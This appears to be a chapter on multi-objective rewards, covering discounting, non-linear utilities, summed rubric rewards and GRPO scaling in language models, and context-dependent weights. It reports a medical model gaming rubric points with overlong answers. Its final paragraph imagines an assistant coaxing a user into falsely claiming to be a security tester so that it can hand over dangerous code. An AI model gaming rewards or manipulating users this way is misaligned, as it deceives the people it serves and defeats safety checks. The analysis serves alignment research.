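The equations for a weighted sum used the same discount factor, γ, for every value. Pitis gives an example in which the discount factors differ. An agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because future play hardly matters to the agent today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns with equal weights.

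| Day | Worth of playing that day, seen from day 0 | Worth of working that day, seen from day 0 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | Work |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, for a total of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working from the start. But the next day the agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 again and puts work off for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

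This agent violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom because a day of play at the start halves differences in later play but multiplies differences in later work by 0.9. No single discount factor γ(t) fits both.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the agent to obey expected utility theory and Pareto indifference, and to agree tomorrow with the plans it makes today. He also requires every value to count, and the method of combining them to work for any preferences about time. Together, these requirements imply that the combined discount equals the discount for each value, so no method can meet them all unless all the values share one discount.

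The agent can also avoid this problem if it stores one extra number for each value. In the example, the weight on play relative to work has to fall to five-ninths of its previous level each day. An agent that keeps track of this plays once and then works. It still maximises a weighted sum of returns, so Pitis's result is an objection to replacing that sum with a fixed weighted reward. A designer who wants to keep the simpler method can apply the same discount to all the values, but then has to justify that discount. If a household robot works for a couple who differ in patience, its discount will differ from that of at least one of them.

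### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by arguing that we can understand all the abilities we associate with intelligence as means of maximising reward. A squirrel that maximises food has to see, remember where it buried its nuts and plan for winter, so one simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce all these abilities. They thought a single reward could also handle multiple objectives, since it can represent a weighted combination of them.

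Peter Vamplew and his co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They agreed that reward is important but denied that it should be a single number. They argued that animals have several drives, and that an agent that learns about its objectives separately can adapt faster when priorities change. They also thought that maximising a single number carried an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it did produce intelligence.

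The two sides are partly answering different questions. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports Vamplew's side on what designers can express, since a weighted combination can't replace a threshold on safety. It doesn't show whether perception and planning would emerge from a single reward. The argument about changing priorities is a good reason to record the scores separately, because a total of 5 might come from (5, 0) or (0, 5). It is a weaker reason not to train on the total, since a developer can do both.

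In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir avoid choosing a formula for combining the values. They treat the alignment scores for several values as a list of rewards and assume only that a higher score on any value is better. They then compute the Pareto-optimal policies and let the organisation that will use them choose among them.

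Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, go further and drop completeness by letting people who compare two runs answer that they are incomparable. Most preference-learning systems would discard that answer. Their system then learns a separate utility for each objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats such answers sensibly leads to a *convex* training problem, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Their learner can therefore get stuck on an inferior solution.

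### Why non-linear objectives are hard to train

The Bellman equation works because the total reward splits into what the agent gets now and what it gets later. Non-linear functions don't split this way. For example, the square root of 9 + 16 is 5, but the separate square roots add up to 7. An agent with a non-linear utility therefore has to consider what it has already collected, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of maximising the lower of two totals.

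Even that isn't enough when the utility applies to average results and outcomes are random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship has to deliver goods to another planet and bring back the payment. Each way, it can take an indirect route that is slow but safe, a direct route that is faster but has pirates, or a teleporter that is instant but fails 15% of the time. The designer wants to minimize the average time while completing at least 88% of missions.

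| Way out, way back | Missions completed | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22.0 | Meets the target, but slowest |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 | What the agent learns |
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 | What the designer wants |
| Teleporter, indirect | 85% | 8.5 | Misses the target |

The learning method estimates the results of each action from the current planet onwards. It rules out actions with a chance of success below the 88% target and picks the fastest of the rest. At the far planet, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent prefers it to the slower indirect route. That leaves little room for risk on the outward journey, where the agent must take the indirect route to keep the overall chance of success above 88%. Taking the direct route out and the indirect route home would have been just as safe and more than five time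 units faster.

Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because every ship that reaches the far planet has a mission score of zero so far. To choose well there, the agent would need to know how many ships were lost on the way, but a ship that arrives has no record of those losses.

A weighted sum can't select the designer's policy either, because a mixture of other policies is better on both scores. If the ships may choose their outward route at random, they can use the teleporter for 65% of missions and the indirect route for the rest, and always return by the indirect route. This completes just over 90% of missions in an average of 13.2 units of time. A weighted sum selects the slowest policy if a completed mission has a weight of more than 90 units of time, and a policy that misses the target at any lower weight. The best acceptable policy it selects therefore takes 22.0 units, so the flawed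 non-linear method, at 19.9 units, still does better on the designer's own measure.

Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, tried several fixes. Giving the agent statistics about all its previous runs helped, but it still didn't always find the right policy. Making it commit to a whole plan at the start worked reliably on this problem, but the number of plans grows too fast for this to work on larger problems. Vamplew and colleagues point to methods that adjust the policy as a whole, instead of estimating each action separately, as another solution.

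### Summed rewards in language models

Developers of language models mostly use methods of that kind. The model writes a complete answer, one or more judges score it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the judges score only the complete answer, developers can use the product or minimum of the scores as the reward as easily as the sum. The Bellman argument, which is the best argument for linearity elsewhere, therefore has little force here.

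Developers still use weighted sums. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most work on aligning language models with several objectives reduces the rewards to one number, though not always with fixed weights. Some developers train a separate *reward model*, a network that predicts people's judgements, for each value. Others give a judge a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. The judge can check each criterion separately, with the results combined in a weighted sum, or read the whole list and give a single score.

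In an early test, Williams combined the scores for the twelve principles using several formulas, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a product. All the models did much better than one trained with a single reward model, but the differences between formulas were no larger than noise. GPT-2-medium, the model used in the test, is tiny by current standards and may have been too weak to respond to the differences. Different formulas also usually favor the same answer when it is better on nearly every principle.

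Newer studies do find differences, the largest of them in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. It measured *coverage*, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria doctors wrote to judge whether the model got the main decision right.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
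|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum led the model to collect easy points. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. The incentive was already visible in tests on the untrained model's answers, where naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

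The alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as one for ruling out emergencies and one for deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Extra advice can no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group, but the points from different groups are still added together.

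Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered none. This is good evidence that compensation caused some of the loss. But most of the loss remained even with the full method, and using a judge that scored the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% without explicit groups. Training the model to imitate good answers left appropriateness above its starting level and also raised coverage. The harm also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the sum.

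Criteria can also depend on each other, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out, and a flat sum does not account for this. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) estimate an answer's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it passes and fails, much as examiners estimate a student's ability from exam questions. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than a standard method, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science.

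### Scales and hidden weights

The old problem of units also arises in language-model training. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. It adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first answer earns neither reward. GRPO gives the answers −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both.

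Liu and colleagues instead standardise each reward separately before adding. The second case then gives −1.41 and 1.41, so training reinforces an answer that earns both rewards more strongly. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with their method, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

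Both procedures alter the effective weights of the rewards. If a developer adds the rewards first, the one that varies most dominates the total, as *Two is better than one* (2026) reports. If a developer standardises each reward first, its weight depends on how many answers earn it. With 16 answers, a reward that only one earns counts about twice as much as a reward that half earn. The exchange rate between two values therefore changes from prompt to prompt, even though the developer never changed the weights.

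Making the scales equal doesn't always help either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied a judge that scores its confidence that an answer meets each criterion. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average score of answers that met it and the average score of those that didn't. The gaps averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so under equal weights some criteria counted more than twice as much as others. When they used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gap, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

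Part of the reason is noise. A small gap often means that the judge can't tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so stretching the gap also stretches the judge's errors. Fan and colleagues do better by clipping extreme scores before adding them. Clipping is non-linear, but here it helps to recover an equally weighted sum from an unreliable judge. The study's correct ranking orders answers by the number of criteria they meet, so the result isn't evidence that values combine non-linearly.

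### Does changing the weights change behaviour?

People who defend weights as a way to control an agent assume that changing the weights changes the agent's behavior. Liu and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter language model that earned one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for keeping its answer short. They kept the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

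Liu and colleagues attribute this to brevity being easier to learn than correctness, since the model learns to be brief long before it learns to be right. But a weighted sum can produce the same result even with perfect training, because the best policy changes only when the ratio of the weights crosses certain thresholds.

A different rule, which gave the model the length reward only for *correct* answers, worked better. Accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length under this rule made answers steadily and predictably longer. Brevity adds no value to a wrong answer under this rule, just as tact added none to the adviser's emergency warnings, and no additive formula for correctness and length can represent that.

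Training a new model for every set of weights takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for ways to offer a choice of weights with less training. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) is about finding a small collection of language models that serves many weightings. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model per value and take a weighted sum of the changes to their parameters. This isn't the same as a weighted sum of scores, and Xu and colleagues note that merging models this way often makes them worse on some values. They reduce this interference by training the changes to be as independent of each other as possible.

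A third option is to give the weights to a single policy as an input. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights control such a policy in three video games. They ran it with 30 evenly spread sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each weight and the return on its objective. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return.

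| Game | Correlation for each of its three objectives |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| A multiplayer battle game | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |

In Snake, raising the weight on one objective tended to lower the return on it. The weighted sum can't be the cause. When one weight rises and the others stay the same, an agent that maximises the sum exactly can't get a lower return on that objective. If it did, it would have done better to keep its old policy. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward, among other causes.

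The usual measures of quality didn't reveal the problem. A policy that ignored the weights scored higher on hypervolume than the adjustable one in both Snake and the battle game. A developer who reports only such measures could therefore offer users controls that do nothing or work backwards. Liu and colleagues tested small agents in games, but their results suggest that developers of language models should run the same check.

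### Weights that depend on context

Many objections to fixed weights concern trade-offs that change with the situation. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) raises such an objection to combining rewards into one number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest a separate set of weights for each context, which would answer the objection while keeping most of the advantages of a sum. If the weights depend only on the current state, the weighted reward is still an ordinary reward, so the Bellman equation applies.

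The agent's ranking no longer depends only on its total score for each value, though. Suppose a driver weights time and fuel 2 to 1 in the country and 1 to 2 in town, where fumes affect more people. Two routes each take 2 units of time and 2 units of fuel in total:

| Route | Country (time, fuel) | Town (time, fuel) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 |
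| Second | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |

The driver prefers the second route although the two are equal on both values. This violates Pareto indifference, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. The preference is still sensible, and the conflict disappears if the model counts fuel burned in town and fuel burned in the country as separate values, and does the same for time. Context-dependent weights are in effect fixed weights on a longer list of values. With five values and ten contexts, the modeler has to estimate 50 weights.

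Some methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them to the stage of training, because some rewards stop providing useful information early on. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that adaptive weights reach better combinations of scores in fewer steps than fixed ones. Both methods help a developer find a good model, but they don't make the finished model weigh safety differently for a stranger and a professional.

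An agent that can influence the context may also have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose an assistant's weights on usefulness and danger are 1 and 1 for authorised security testers but 1 and 4 for everyone else. Code with usefulness 10 and danger 5 scores 10 − 5 = 5 for a tester and 10 − 20 = −10 for a stranger, while refusing scores 0. If the assistant can get a stranger to claim to be a tester, and the system believes the claim, the assistant's score rises from 0 to 5 although the code is as dangerous as before. This can't happen if the context is fixed before the assistant says anything, for instance by account records it can't change. But in a long conversation where the system infers the context from what the user says, training would reward the assistant for asking leading questions.
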